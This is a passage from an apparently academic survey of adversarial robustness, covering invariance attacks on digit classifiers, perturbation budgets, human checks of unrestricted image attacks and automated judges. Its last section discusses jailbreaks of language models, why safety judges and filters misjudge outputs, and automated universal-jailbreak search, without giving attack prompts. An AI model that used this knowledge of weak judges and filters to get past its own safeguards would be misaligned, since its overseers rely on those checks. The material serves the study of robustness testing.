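The conflict is harder to see if the negative point moves to −0.9, because its ball then runs from −1.2 to −0.6 and no longer meets the other one. A model that switches from negative to positive at −0.4 now has 100% robust accuracy, and a certifier could prove it. But the model wrongly labels −0.15 positive, and −0.15 lies inside the ball around 0.1. So the correct label can change inside a ball even when differently labelled pictures in a dataset lie at least two budgets apart, as in the evidence that Mangal and colleagues cite.

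### Invariance attacks on handwritten digits

An invariance attack looks for inputs like −0.15. The attacker changes a picture within the budget until people see another class, while the model's answer stays put. If f(x) is the model's answer and O(x) the label that people give, the attack on a correctly classified picture x succeeds when it finds an x* with

f(x*) = f(x),  O(x*) ≠ O(x)  and  ‖x* − x‖ ≤ ε

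Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2019), in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance Caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*, tried this on MNIST, the one dataset on which many researchers considered norm-ball robustness nearly solved. Their method never consults the model:

1. Take a test digit, say an 8, and all training digits of other classes.
2. Rotate, shift, shear and resize those digits slightly, and find a version close to the 8, perhaps a 3.
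3. For an l0 attack, sort the pixels that differ strongly into clusters and copy some of the clusters into the 8. A generative network picks the combination that looks most like a 3.
4. For an l∞ attack, blend the 8 towards the other digit without changing any pixel by more than 0.3, on a scale from 0 to 1.

The l0 attack changed about 26 of the 784 pixels on average. Forty people then labelled the altered images, mixed with unaltered digits. The most common answer differed from the original label for 55 of 100 l0 images and 21 of 100 l∞ images. At least 70% of the raters agreed on the new label for 48 of the l0 images and 14 of the l∞ images.

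In a follow-up paper, *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, the same five researchers (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) added a budget of 0.4, at which the automatic attack changed the label of 37% of digits. One of them also altered 50 digits by hand in an image editor. People gave a new label to 26% of these images at 0.3 and 88% at 0.4.

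The table shows how often models agreed with people on the images that people had relabelled. ABS and Binary-ABS are defences by Schott and colleagues, and the last model was adversarially trained with PGD at an l∞ budget of 0.3.

| Attack | Undefended | ABS | Binary-ABS | PGD-hardened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| l0 | 80% | 58% | 47% | 56% |
| l∞, 0.3 | 33% | 14% | 0% | 0% |
| l∞, 0.4 | 51% | 18% | 8% | 16% |

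Binary-ABS shows how a defence can cause this failure. It rounds each pixel to black or white before classifying. If an attacker draws a grey stroke of brightness 0.4 on a black background, people see the stroke and may read a 1 as a 4. The model rounds the stroke back to black, so it classifies the same input as before. By the usual measure, Binary-ABS had 60% robust accuracy at 0.4.

The comparison with the undefended model is weaker than it looks. The row for 0.3 has only 21 images, so 33% against 0% means seven images against none. In the 2019 paper, the undefended model scored 54% on the l0 images, about the same as ABS, and 0% on the l∞ images, so those l∞ results gave no evidence that hardening did harm. A later experiment by Tramèr and colleagues is more convincing. They trained the same network at budgets from 0 to 0.4 and found that agreement with people fell as the budget rose.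 A model trained at 0.2 had only 6% accuracy under PGD at 0.3, yet it was more vulnerable than an undefended model to invariance attacks of that size.

Certification does not help, because a valid proof can guarantee the original label for an image that now shows something else. One MNIST model was proven to be at least 87% accurate under perturbations of up to 0.4. On the 100 automatic images at that limit, it gave the original label 96% of the time and the label that people gave 63% of the time. On the handmade images, it matched people's labels 12% of the time. A model that always gave the original label would match people's labels equally often, since people had relabelled 37% of the automatic images and 88% of the handmade ones.

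Such a model can still do well on ordinary MNIST test digits because they are all centred and cleaned up. This means a crude cue such as the number of bright pixels helps to identify an 8, and small pixel changes barely affect that cue. Tramèr and colleagues also rotated and shifted the digits during training to discourage reliance on such cues. The models then agreed with people more often, but those trained at large perturbation budgets still did worse than an undefended one.

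A related attack removes the upper limit on the size of the change and looks for large changes that don't affect the model's answer. According to *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (2026), it is an open question whether robustness to small changes helps or hurts against this attack.

### Why no single budget prevents both kinds of error

Tramèr and colleagues also argue more generally that any robustness budget leaves room for one of two errors. For a given picture, let ε* be the size of the smallest change that makes people see another class. Suppose that some larger change leaves the label the same, as a slight rotation often does. A model made robust up to ε* or less may still misclassify the rotated picture, which lies outside the ball. If the model is made robust beyond ε*, it must keep its old answer for a picture that people now see as another class.

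A better distance measure would avoid the dilemma only if it always put pictures with the same label closer together than pictures with different labels. Building one is as hard as building a perfect classifier. With such a measure, one labelled example of each class would be enough to classify every new picture correctly, by giving it the label of the nearest example. Conversely, a perfect classifier could be used to define the distance as 0 between pictures with the same label and 1 between all others. LPIPS and its successors therefore cannot fully avoid the dilemma unless someone has already solved the classification task they are meant to help with.

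Defenders of small norm balls can accept all of this, since they claim only that robustness inside the ball is necessary. That claim requires the budget to stay below ε* for nearly every test picture. Whether it does depends on the dataset, and MNIST at 0.3 is a bad guide because that budget is nearly ten times the usual 8/255 on CIFAR-10.

### At the budgets used for photographs

With a large enough perturbation budget, an attacker can change what a photograph shows. Tramèr and colleagues replaced a goldfinch with a pineapple at an l2 distance of 19, while random noise of the same size was imperceptible.

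Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, measured how large a change an attacker needs to alter the category people see in an image. They ran PGD against a network trained to resist adversarial attacks, using photographs of 224 by 224 pixels, and showed the altered images to online participants for a fifth of a second each. Participants chose among nine categories, such as dog, bird and crab. At an l2 budget of 30, about 90% of answers no longer named the original category. When the attack targeted a particular category, people chose that category 60% of the time, compared with 11% expected from guessing. Random changes of the same size leave recognition intact, and changes designed against a normally trained network had almost no effect on people. Varying the viewing time between a tenth and eight-tenths of a second made little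 difference.

A budget of 30 is modest beside the typical distance between two ImageNet photographs, which is about 130. It is still ten times the budget of 3 used to harden the network. The share of people who named the intended category passed 10% only at a budget of about 9. The usual l∞ budget on ImageNet, 4/255, cannot produce a change that large, since even a picture in which every number moves by the full amount has an l2 change of only

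(4/255) × √150,528 ≈ 6.1

The experiment therefore gives little reason to expect that many correct labels change within the standard ImageNet budget. It can't rule this out, because people may stop recognizing the original category before they recognize the intended one, and a network closer to human vision might find smaller changes that alter what people see.

CIFAR-10's pictures are far smaller, and attacks within the standard budget can produce pictures that no longer fit their original label. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) trained the model that tops RobustBench's list with 73.71% robust accuracy. Three team members and GPT-4 then each labelled the 2,629 attacked pictures that the model got wrong. A picture counted as valid if two of the four labellers named the original class, or if one of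 the people did so with high confidence.

By that rule, 727 pictures were invalid. In about 280 of them (39%), most people gave the same wrong answer as the model. The rest showed no clear object. Without the invalid pictures, the model's score rises to 79.49%. The pictures came from AutoAttack, an ordinary attack that tries to change the model's answer, so reusing their old labels made the model look worse than it was, whereas invariance attacks expose models that look better than they are.

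Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that people would average 90.46% on the full set of attacked pictures, assuming they correctly label every picture that the model does. They also predict, from a large number of training runs, that hardened models will level off near 90%, however much computing power goes into them. The two figures are strikingly close, but the human one rests on three raters from the team. These raters did about 25% worse on the attacked pictures than on the unaltered versions, which implies that they also misread more than a tenth of the originals, errors that the attack can't have caused.

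The 280 or so pictures with a clear new label make up about 3% of the test set, and people could still read nearly three-quarters of the pictures that the model got wrong. So on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, robustness in the ball is close to a necessary condition. But a model that saw exactly as people do would probably score several points below perfect, and the shortfall would count as a weakness on a leaderboard.

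This distortion will probably grow as defences improve, since attacks on hardened networks are the ones that change what people see. Fort (2025), a designer of one such defence, gives informal evidence of it from two CIFAR-100 pictures altered at 8/255 in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*. A lecture audience, choosing from a short list of labels, took an altered house for a road and an altered sea for a mountain, as the model had. *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025) describes a trial in which people often noticed changes of 8/255, but someone can notice a change and still see the same object.

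### Smaller budgets and budgets for each picture

The simplest fix is a smaller budget. On the line, any budget below 0.1 removes the conflict between −0.1 and 0.1. But a single budget must be small enough for the picture closest to another class, which makes the test too weak everywhere else. *On the (Un-)Avoidability of Adversarial Examples* (Chowdhury and Urner, 2021) illustrates this with four points on a plane. Two with different labels lie 0.2 apart, and the other two, also with different labels, lie 1.1 apart. The first pair limits the budget to 0.1, although the second would allow 0.55. Jacobsen and colleagues had the same problem with digits, because some pairs of classes were easier to turn into each other than others.

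Chowdhury and Urner therefore want the budget to vary. Ideally, a model should give one answer around each point for as far as the best possible classifier does. Nobody has that classifier, so they substitute a rule that needs only labelled data:

εᵢ = c · (distance from xᵢ to the nearest example with a different label),  with c ≤ ½

Two balls with different labels then cannot overlap, because neither radius exceeds half the distance between their centres. For centres at −0.1 and 0.1, the rule allows a budget of 0.1, which solves the original problem.

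The rule fails in the second version of the example. The data are at −0.9 and 0.1, so half the distance between them is 0.5, and the ball around 0.1 stretches from −0.4 to 0.6. This is worse than the fixed budget of 0.3 because the ball contains more numbers whose correct label is negative. The rule works only if the data include examples near the true border between classes, and the invariance attacks succeeded on MNIST because the dataset had no such digits.

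Other methods set the budget partly from the model's own behavior. *Improving Adversarial Training using Vulnerability-Aware Perturbation Budget* (2024) scales the usual 8/255 for each training picture according to the model's margin. *Adaptive Certified Training* (2023) uses the largest radius it can certify around each input, up to a "perceptual" limit that someone must choose in advance. These methods may train better models, but a tester can't use them to find where the correct label changes. A model may have a wide margin or a large certified radius because it is insensitive to a stroke that changes the correct label.

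A tester who wanted to base the budget on what people see would have to search for the smallest change that gives each picture a new label, then have people confirm the new label. This gives only an upper limit on the safe budget, because the search may miss a smaller change. On MNIST with a budget of 0.4, for example, hand editing changed labels more than twice as often as the automatic attack did. Bartoldson and colleagues suggest keeping the budget and removing the pictures that an attack makes invalid. That takes less work, but their list of 727 pictures comes from attacks on one model. Attacks on another model would produce different pictures, which people would also have to label.

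## Can anyone check that an unrestricted adversarial example is valid?

An unrestricted attack may change what a picture shows, so somebody has to look at the result. Researchers disagree about what that person should check, and they use at least three tests:

- same label: people still name the object that the original picture showed
- unnoticed change: people do not realize that anyone has altered the picture
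- natural appearance: the picture looks like something a camera could have recorded

These tests can give different answers for the same picture, as some invented cases show:

| Altered picture | Same label | Unnoticed change | Natural appearance |
|---|---|---|---|
| A white car recoloured a plausible blue, shown alone | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The same blue car, shown beside the original | Yes | No | Yes |
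| A green lizard tinted bright red | Yes | No | No |
| A dog skilfully replaced by a cat, shown alone | No | Yes | Yes |

Poursaeed and colleagues ran separate experiments to test whether people would give their generated pictures the intended labels and whether the pictures looked real. In the first, three online workers classified each of 4,800 attacked pictures of indoor and outdoor scenes and objects. The majority answer matched the intended label for 99.7% of the pictures with altered detail and 98.7% of those with altered style. In the realism experiment, however, people judged more than a quarter of the attacked pictures to be fake.

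The right test depends on the attacker. For example, Gilmer and colleagues describe a phone thief, a video pirate and a banned visitor, none of whom has to hide a change from someone who is looking for one.

### Where the demand for unnoticed changes comes from

In *SCOOTER*, which they released in 2025 and revised in 2026, Dren Fazlija and colleagues make unnoticed change part of the definition of an unrestricted adversarial example. They start from a picture x that has exactly one correct label, which the model f gives it. An attacker turns x into x′ by a method that has no norm limit on the pixels. The result counts if it meets three conditions:

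1. The label that people most often give x′ is the one they most often give x.
2. The model f gives x′ some other label.
3. |average rating of x′ − average rating of x| ≤ Δ

People rate how real or how edited each picture looks, and Δ is the largest difference in ratings that the tester will ignore. Altered pictures are compared with the collection that the originals came from, not with an ideal photograph. Many ImageNet pictures are old, badly lit and low in resolution, and an altered picture should not be rated lower for having the same flaws.

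Fazlija and colleagues present this as a formal version of what earlier authors had assumed, and they cite two sources for it. One is Brown and colleagues' bird-or-bicycle proposal, which fits poorly because it requires only an unambiguous picture of a real bird or bicycle. A new photograph has no original, so there is no change to notice, and an edited picture is allowed even if the editing is obvious.

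A photograph of a bicycle under a bright green sky could therefore win a prize under Brown and colleagues' rules but not count as an adversarial example under *SCOOTER*'s definition. Conversely, a subtly edited picture could meet *SCOOTER*'s label condition, which requires only that the most common answer stay the same, but fail in the contest because one judge hesitated.

The other source is an ImageNet competition that Alibaba and Tsinghua University ran in 2021. Chen, Mao and colleagues (2021), in *Unrestricted Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet Competition*, describe unrestricted attacks as making "large and visible modifications" that don't stop people from recognizing the picture. This condition also concerns the image's label, although the competition's scoring included further criteria.

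### How the 2021 competition scored validity

The organizers chose 15,000 photographs that the target models classified correctly, 15 from each of ImageNet's thousand categories, and used 5,000 in each of three stages. Contestants altered the photographs without access to the target models. In the first two stages a computer scored the results:

score = 100 × S_ASR × S_FID × S_LPIPS

S_ASR is the attack success rate. The other two factors stand in for human judges and run from 0 to 1:

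S_FID = √(1 − min(FID, 200)/200)

S_LPIPS = √(1 − 2(d − 0.2))

FID (Fréchet inception distance) compares the statistics of two whole collections of pictures, as a neural network represents them. Here d is the LPIPS distance between altered and original pictures, with values below 0.2 raised to 0.2 and those above 0.7 lowered to 0.7. An attack with 80% success, an FID of 38 and an LPIPS distance of 0.38 would score 100 × 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 57.6. The organizers added the LPIPS factor to stop people from submitting unrelated pictures found online, which might fool the models but would reveal little about attacks.

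People scored the final stage. Five annotators saw each altered picture beside its original and voted on whether the subject had changed. Five also graded the picture's quality on a five-level scale, whose top level meant that it was basically the same as the original. The final score was

Σ S_s × S_q / 5

over the pictures that fooled the model, where S_s is 1 if the majority thought the subject unchanged and 0 otherwise, and S_q is the average grade. (The paper numbers the best level 1 and the worst 5, but the formula only makes sense if 5 is best.) A picture that kept its subject and had an average grade of 4 earned 0.8 points. One that lost its subject earned nothing, however good it looked.

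This scoring separates the label test from the others better than *SCOOTER*'s definition does, because a visible change lowers the score without disqualifying the picture. The winning team scored 2,210 out of 5,000. Its pictures that fooled the model averaged 2.85 out of 5 for quality, with a zero for any that no longer showed their original subject, and the runner-up's averaged 2.3. The best attacks from about a hundred teams were therefore far from imperceptible.

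The scoring also drew contestants back towards the norm ball, because it rewarded closeness to the original picture even though the rules allowed large changes. The fourth-placed team tried several kinds of attack and settled on l∞ changes because they got a higher machine score. The fifth-placed team set an l∞ limit of 16 levels. The winners tried limits of 4, 6, 8, 12, 16, 32 and 64 levels on each picture and kept the smallest that fooled a separate set of models. As Fazlija and colleagues point out, that makes the winning entry a bounded attack. Its largest limit, however, was sixteen times the usual ImageNet budget.

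### Why "no significant difference" does not show sameness

*SCOOTER*'s rating condition requires evidence that two averages are nearly equal, which the usual statistical tests aren't designed to provide. Those tests produce a p-value, the probability of getting data at least as extreme as those observed if there were no real difference. A p-value below 0.05 conventionally counts as significant evidence of a difference. A higher one may mean that any difference is negligible, or that the study was too small to detect it.

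*Beyond "Non-Significant" Results* (Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner, 2026) gives an example comparing heart rates in two small groups. The p-value is 0.28, so a careless researcher might report that the groups did not differ. But if only differences of up to 3 beats a minute are too small to matter, the data can't rule out one that matters, so they show neither that the groups differ nor that they are practically the same. An attack's designers could benefit from this mistake without meaning to. If they showed their pictures to ten people and found no significant difference, they would have learned very little, and a smaller study would be even more likely to give that result.

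Equivalence testing reverses the burden of proof. The researcher first chooses the limits Δ_L and Δ_U between which a difference is too small to matter, then assumes that the true difference lies *outside* them and tries to refute that. The standard procedure uses two one-sided tests, known as TOST. As set out by Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, the calculation for two group averages M₁ and M₂ is

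t_L = (M₁ − M₂ − Δ_L) / SE

t_U = (M₁ − M₂ − Δ_U) / SE

where SE, the standard error, measures how much the difference would vary by chance from one sample to the next. The groups count as equivalent if t_L is high enough and t_U is low enough.

Lakens takes his example from an attempt to repeat a finding that seeing organic food makes people's moral judgements harsher. On a seven-point scale, 95 people in the control group averaged 5.25 and 89 who had seen organic food averaged 5.22. The limits were ±0.384 and the standard error was about 0.132, which gives

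t_L = (0.03 + 0.384) / 0.132 ≈ 3.1

t_U = (0.03 − 0.384) / 0.132 ≈ −2.7

With samples of this size, the cut-offs are about 1.65 and −1.65, so the data rule out a difference beyond the limits in either direction, though no test can show that the difference is exactly zero.

A difference can also be statistically significant but small enough to ignore. This is probably true of the human study of cAdv, a colour attack that Bhattad and colleagues present in *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples via Semantic Manipulation* (2019). They report showing online workers an altered photograph and its original for three seconds and asking which looked realistic. Workers chose the altered one 47.6% of the time. Guessing would give 50%, so the researchers concluded that people had a hard time telling the two apart.

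At least ten workers judged each of 600 pairs. If those roughly 6,000 judgements were independent, the standard error would be about 0.65 percentage points, and 47.6% would be nearly four standard errors below 50%. That would mean the workers could tell the pictures apart slightly better than chance. But the difference would also pass an equivalence test with limits of ±5 points, so someone who considered a difference of that size harmless could fairly call the pictures equivalent for this task. The same attack did very badly in *SCOOTER*'s study, which gave people a different task.

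### What 346 raters made of six attacks

Fazlija and colleagues wanted a procedure that other researchers could copy, which they had outlined in an extended abstract, *How Real Is Real?* (2024). They recruited participants online through Prolific. Each first had to read five colour-blindness plates correctly and to pick out the edited picture in at least five of six pairs. Those who passed then rated 106 pictures one at a time on this scale:

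| Rating | Meaning |
|---|---|
| −2 | Definitely modified |
| −1 | Probably modified |
| 0 | Unsure |
| +1 | Probably real |
| +2 | Definitely real |

Fifty of the pictures were untouched photographs, fifty were adversarial examples, and six were attention checks, such as a picture with a written instruction to choose a certain rating. The selection was random, so a participant would not usually see both versions of the same photograph. After the researchers excluded people who failed the checks, 346 participants remained across six studies, each testing one attack. They gave 17,300 ratings of real photographs and the same number of adversarial examples.

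The victim model was a ResNet-50 hardened at an l∞ budget of 4/255, the most robust model of that design on RobustBench at that budget. Fazlija and colleagues chose it to push attackers beyond small pixel changes. Of ImageNet's 50,000 validation images, they kept 2,966 that showed exactly one ImageNet object, had no visible editing and were easy for the model. Otherwise an attacker could get credit for an error the model would have made anyway, or for changing its prediction from one correct label to another.

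Three of the attacks change colours. One is Hosseini and Poovendran's uniform shift of hue and saturation, which Fazlija and colleagues call SemAdv, and the others are cAdv and Natural Color Fool (NCF). The remaining three, DiffAttack, AdvPP and ACA, use diffusion models. The success rates and average ratings were as follows:

| Attack | Success rate | Mean rating, altered | Mean rating, real | Gap |
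|---|---|---|---|---|
| SemAdv | 14.2% | −1.063 | 0.921 | 1.98 |
| cAdv | 30.8% | −1.674 | 0.919 | 2.59 |
| NCF | 92.2% | −1.687 | 1.029 | 2.72 |
| DiffAttack | 45.2% | −1.386 | 1.000 | 2.39 |
| AdvPP | 8.1% | −0.519 | 0.587 | 1.11 |
| ACA | 42.8% | −1.155 | 0.715 | 1.87 |

The margin for equivalence was 0.2 rating points in either direction. For AdvPP, the attack that people found hardest to spot, the gap is

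0.587 − (−0.519) = 1.106

and for NCF, which they found easiest, it is

1.029 − (−1.687) = 2.716

These are about 5.5 and 13.6 times the margin. All six attacks failed the equivalence test. Zhang and colleagues, who designed AdvPP, had described its pictures as hard for people to detect. They were harder to detect than those from the other five attacks, but their average rating still fell on the "modified" side of the scale.

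Failing an equivalence test doesn't by itself prove a difference, because in a small enough study every attack would fail, even one whose images were equivalent to real photographs. Here, however, the p-value for the test against the upper limit was 1.000 in all six cases. A one-sided p-value that close to 1 means the test in the opposite direction would be highly significant, so the data do show that people rated real photographs higher by more than 0.2.

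The margin has a weaker basis. Fazlija and colleagues drew 50 participants at random from each of the first three studies, 50 million times per study, and measured how far the average rating for real photographs moved from the full-sample average. The largest difference was 0.193, so they set the margin at 0.2. This shows how much the averages vary with the choice of raters. Tomek and colleagues advise choosing a margin by asking how large a difference would matter in practice, which here might mean how large a gap would lead a moderator or a guard to act. The choice makes no difference for these attacks, because every gap would exceed even a margin of 1, but it could decide the result for a better attack.

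The average rating for real photographs varied between studies, although the photographs came from the same collection. It was lowest in the AdvPP and ACA studies, where participants also averaged about 23 minutes instead of 18 or 19. Fazlija and colleagues think that less obvious alterations made people doubt the real photographs too. Because of this variation, the gap between the ratings of real and altered pictures is a better guide than the rating of the altered pictures alone. For example, SemAdv's pictures have a higher average rating than ACA's, but ACA has the smaller gap.

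### Success and visibility

The attack with the highest success rate had the largest gap, and the one with the lowest success rate had the smallest. Ranking the six attacks by Fazlija and colleagues' averages for success rate and gap gives a rank correlation of about 0.71, where 1 would mean identical orders. This suggests that success against the model is correlated with how well people are deceived, although they conclude otherwise. Six attacks are too few to establish a pattern, but these hint that an attacker who accepts more visible changes can fool a hardened model more often.

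A seventh study found the same pattern with GA-DMI-FSA, an unrestricted relative of the attack that won the 2021 competition. The attack is run on a group of other models and relies on the results transferring to the target model. Only 108 of the 2,966 attempts (3.6%) succeeded. The altered pictures averaged −0.518 and the real ones 0.487, a gap of 1.01, so this attack also failed the equivalence test.

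Within a single attack, visibility seems to matter much less. Fazlija and colleagues tested the adversarial examples on four more classifiers, none of them hardened, and counted how many each picture fooled. The rank correlation between that count and people's ratings ranged from −0.16 for DiffAttack to 0.08 for cAdv. They take this as a sign that their findings are not specific to one target model. This is weak evidence, because all of the pictures came from attacks on the hardened ResNet-50. An attack on an undefended model might succeed with a smaller change that people would miss.

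That could partly explain cAdv's two very different results. Fazlija and colleagues suggest that fooling a hardened model may require more obvious changes than fooling the undefended models in earlier papers, and that those papers may have printed the best-looking pictures. Bhattad and colleagues also gave workers three seconds with each pair, while *SCOOTER*'s participants could study each picture for as long as they liked.

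They also knew what to look for. The advertisement read "How good are you at detecting modified images?", the instructions showed examples of filters, noise, greyscale and unnaturally sharp edges, and a leaderboard rewarded correct answers. Half of the pictures in the main task had been attacked. The study is a reasonable test of whether people can detect an alteration at all, but it probably overstates how often they would notice one in ordinary use, because a security guard or someone scrolling past a post would be less suspicious.

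An average also hides differences between pictures, and an attacker can choose which ones to use. AdvPP fooled the model on about 240 photographs. If a tenth of the results looked genuine to people, the attacker could pick out those two dozen by eye. A security test would need to report how many pictures both fool the model and pass as real, as well as the average.

The study also doesn't test the label condition in its own definition, because participants rated how edited a picture looked but didn't say what it showed. This matters most for ACA, which, according to Fazlija and colleagues, effectively draws a new picture that only vaguely resembles the original, often with the main object in an abstract form. People might no longer give some of its successful pictures the original label. NCF's pictures may mostly keep their labels, since garish colours seldom make an object unrecognisable.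 If they do, a model that was supposed to resist attack failed on about nine in ten photographs that people could still recognise. For anyone using the label test, that would be the most important result in the study, but confirming it would require also asking the raters what each picture shows.

### Automated judges

A *SCOOTER* study of one attack costs about £215, including payments to participants whom the checks exclude. Repeating the studies of all six attacks with another victim model would cost roughly $1,750 in participant fees, and making the new pictures would also take computing time. Unsurprisingly, many papers on unrestricted attacks rely on automated scores instead, but Fazlija and colleagues found that these are a poor substitute.

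Fazlija and colleagues first ranked the six attacks on eight image-quality measures. On each measure the best attack got 5 points and the worst got none, for a maximum of 40. NCF scored 31, SemAdv and DiffAttack 21 each, cAdv 19, AdvPP 17 and ACA 11. The researchers call this almost the opposite of the human ranking. NCF, which people spotted most easily, came first, and AdvPP, which they found hardest to spot, came second to last. SemAdv is an exception, as it did fairly well in both rankings.

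Seven of the eight measures compare sets of pictures. On such a measure, a set can score well even if every picture in it has an obvious flaw, as long as the set as a whole has the right mix of objects and shapes. On one of them, the Fréchet distance, where lower is supposed to be better, NCF scored 147 and AdvPP scored 1,865. FID, the naturalness term in the 2021 competition's machine score, uses the same calculation with a different network, so it may well have the same fault.

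Even measures that compare each altered picture with its original matched human ratings poorly for most of the attacks tested. Fazlija and colleagues tested 15 such measures, including LPIPS and SSIM, by checking how closely each one's ranking of the pictures from a given attack matched the ranking by average human rating. The most consistent was TOPIQ, a quality score computed by a neural network. Its rank correlation with the human ratings was 0.46 for SemAdv, 0.27 for DiffAttack and between −0.06 and 0.14 for the other four attacks. Among those four, no measure exceeded 0.17 for cAdv or 0.15 for the other three.

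Laidlaw and colleagues found a correlation of 0.94 between LPIPS and human judgement, but they compared averages for whole attacks, not individual pictures, so their result does not conflict with these figures.

The researchers also gave the rating task to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that accepts pictures and text. They gave it a version of the participants' instructions and one picture per request. Below, its accuracy on real photographs is the share it rated positively, and its accuracy on altered photographs is the share it rated negatively.

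| Pictures | GPT-4o's accuracy | GPT-4o's mean rating | People's mean rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| NCF | 94.7% | −1.50 | −1.69 |
| cAdv | 90.2% | −1.41 | −1.67 |
| SemAdv | 89.1% | −0.91 | −1.06 |
| DiffAttack | 88.7% | −1.51 | −1.39 |
| ACA | 61.4% | −0.63 | −1.16 |
| AdvPP | 29.5% | +0.50 | −0.52 |

GPT-4o also rated 95.8% of the real photographs as real. Rating 2,966 pictures costs about $4.90, so a designer can use the model to reject a clumsy attack before paying for human raters. A favourable rating is much weaker evidence than an unfavourable one, because GPT-4o took most of AdvPP's pictures for real photographs when people, on average, did not. A newer model might do better, but someone would have to compare its ratings with people's on attacks at least as subtle as AdvPP.

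An attacker can also optimize against an automated judge. The third-placed team in the 2021 competition did this by including LPIPS, one of the competition's own scores, in the loss that its attack minimized.

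## How can safety be measured when inputs have no bound, as with language models?

People who test image classifiers have to check that each altered picture still shows what its label says. Someone testing whether a chatbot will explain how to make a nerve agent doesn't have to check the prompt this way, because the developer forbids those instructions whether the prompt is a polite question, a long story or a page of gibberish. The tester still needs a judge to read the model's answer and decide whether it gives the instructions.

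### Rules that hold whatever the input

A jailbreak is an input that gets a language model past its safeguards, so that it produces something its developer forbids. Rando and colleagues explain why researchers have no equivalent of the norm ball for jailbreaks. An image classifier's correct answer depends on the picture, so if an attacker replaces a cat with a dog, "dog" becomes the right answer and the attack has achieved nothing. Researchers therefore limited the change, to keep the cat in the picture. For a language model g, let H be the set of harmful outputs. The model is safe if

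g(x) ∉ H for every possible input x

H is the same for every input, so an attacker doesn't have to preserve an original input, which leaves testers without a natural distance to limit. Researchers could set an artificial limit, such as a fixed-length prefix, but they have mostly chosen not to.

Some tests also let the attacker change the model itself. This would be pointless for image classifiers, since anyone who can retrain one can make it inaccurate. But a person who wants harmful information from a language model may not care if retraining ruins the model's other abilities.

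In practice, H depends on the input more than the formula suggests. Rando and colleagues mention a prompt that contains a harmful passage and asks the model to repeat it. The output is harmful, but the attacker already had the text. Rules can also depend on the user. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report for the company's flagship model, describes stricter rules on some topics for users who may be under 18, so an answer that is acceptable for an adult can be a failure for a teenager. The formula works best for outputs that are unacceptable in any context.

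The difference also helps defenders. Nobody can tell from the label "bird" alone whether a classifier was right, but a second model can read a chatbot's answer and block it if it is harmful. Schwinn and colleagues count such filters among the new opportunities for defence and report that they performed well in experiments.

### Judging the output

Harmful text has no formal definition, and people disagree about what counts. Early jailbreak tests used a program to search answers for set phrases. Most researchers now use another language model as the judge. Rando and colleagues point out that many of these judges count any answer except a refusal as a successful attack, even if it is harmless, and that attackers may be able to fool the judge as well. Human judges are limited too, because someone without the right expertise can't tell whether instructions for a bomb would work.

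Schwinn and colleagues write that language models used as judges are often only slightly more accurate than random guessing. They cite studies of such judges in general, so the claim may be too pessimistic about how well they judge plainly dangerous text.

Even a fairly good judge can distort the results for a safe model. Suppose a model gives 20 harmful answers to 1,000 attacks, and the judge catches 90% of harmful answers but also flags 5% of harmless ones. The judge flags 18 of the 20 harmful answers and 49 of the 980 harmless ones, so the measured attack success rate is 6.7%, although the true rate is 2%. If the developer then eliminates every harmful answer, the measured rate falls only to 5%.

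The opposite error occurs when a defence resembles the judge. If a developer filters answers with the same model that later scores them, the filter removes every answer the judge would flag. The defence then gets a perfect score, even though harmful answers that the model misses still reach the attacker.

Schwinn and colleagues also object to combining different kinds of harm in one score. Some benchmarks count reproducing copyrighted text as a failure of robustness, although some developers never trained their models to avoid it. Those models would lose points for a design choice unrelated to attacks. A model that refuses every request would rank first on a benchmark that measures only harm. Testers therefore have to measure usefulness as well, much as the organizers of the bird-or-bicycle contest had to limit abstention on ordinary pictures.

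### Searching for the worst prompt

Pixel values can change gradually, so a program attacking an image classifier can follow the gradient of the loss. Text consists of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the program can't move 1% of the way from one token to another. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10^100 possible passages of 20 tokens. Gradients indicate only roughly which replacement would help, and Rando and colleagues describe the resulting search as close to random. The program also needs a substitute for its real goal, because nobody can write "harmful" as a loss function.

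According to Schwinn and colleagues, automated attacks on language models typically succeed on considerably fewer than 100% of attempts, even when the model has no defence. Testers therefore lack a check that they have with image classifiers, where an attack should always succeed once the tester removes the limit on perturbation size, and if it doesn't, something is wrong with the test. Automated attacks on language models already have no such limit and still fail often, so a low success rate may mean that the model is robust or that the attack is weak.

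Both papers report that people find stronger attacks than programs do, and both cite a 2024 study of human jailbreakers by Li, Han and colleagues. Programs have improved since. In February 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI systems, announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. A universal jailbreak gets around a model's safety rules for many requests rather than just one. The announcement doesn't establish that programs now beat the best human experts, but it is some evidence against the claim that automated search is too weak to test a strong defence.

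### The real problem or a measurable one

Rando and colleagues record several objections to their own pessimism. One is that testing has become harder because researchers are finally studying the real problem, for which norm balls were only a simplified stand-in. The field could have invented similar toy problems for language models, but it chose to test directly against unrestricted attackers, who can type whatever they like into a chatbot. This is close to what Gilmer and colleagues asked for in 2018.

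The objection is right that unrestricted attacks are a realistic threat model, but tests that use them aren't necessarily reliable. A successful attack exposes a weakness that a real attacker could use, but the tester learns little from a failed one without knowing how thorough the search was. Rando and colleagues therefore still want some research on sub-problems that can be defined exactly.

Another objection is that jailbreaks may be easier to prevent than adversarial images, because a chatbot only has to avoid certain outputs altogether, while a classifier must answer "guacamole" for a picture of guacamole and never for a picture of a cat. Rando and colleagues reply that the same dangerous knowledge can take many forms, including a set of answers that each look harmless. A tester who judges one answer at a time would miss the danger in such a set.

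Rando and colleagues see hardly any improvement in the worst-case safety of language models, since most models still produce harmful text under some attack. Others point out that newer models are harder to attack than older ones, and Rando and colleagues accept that this may be true on average.

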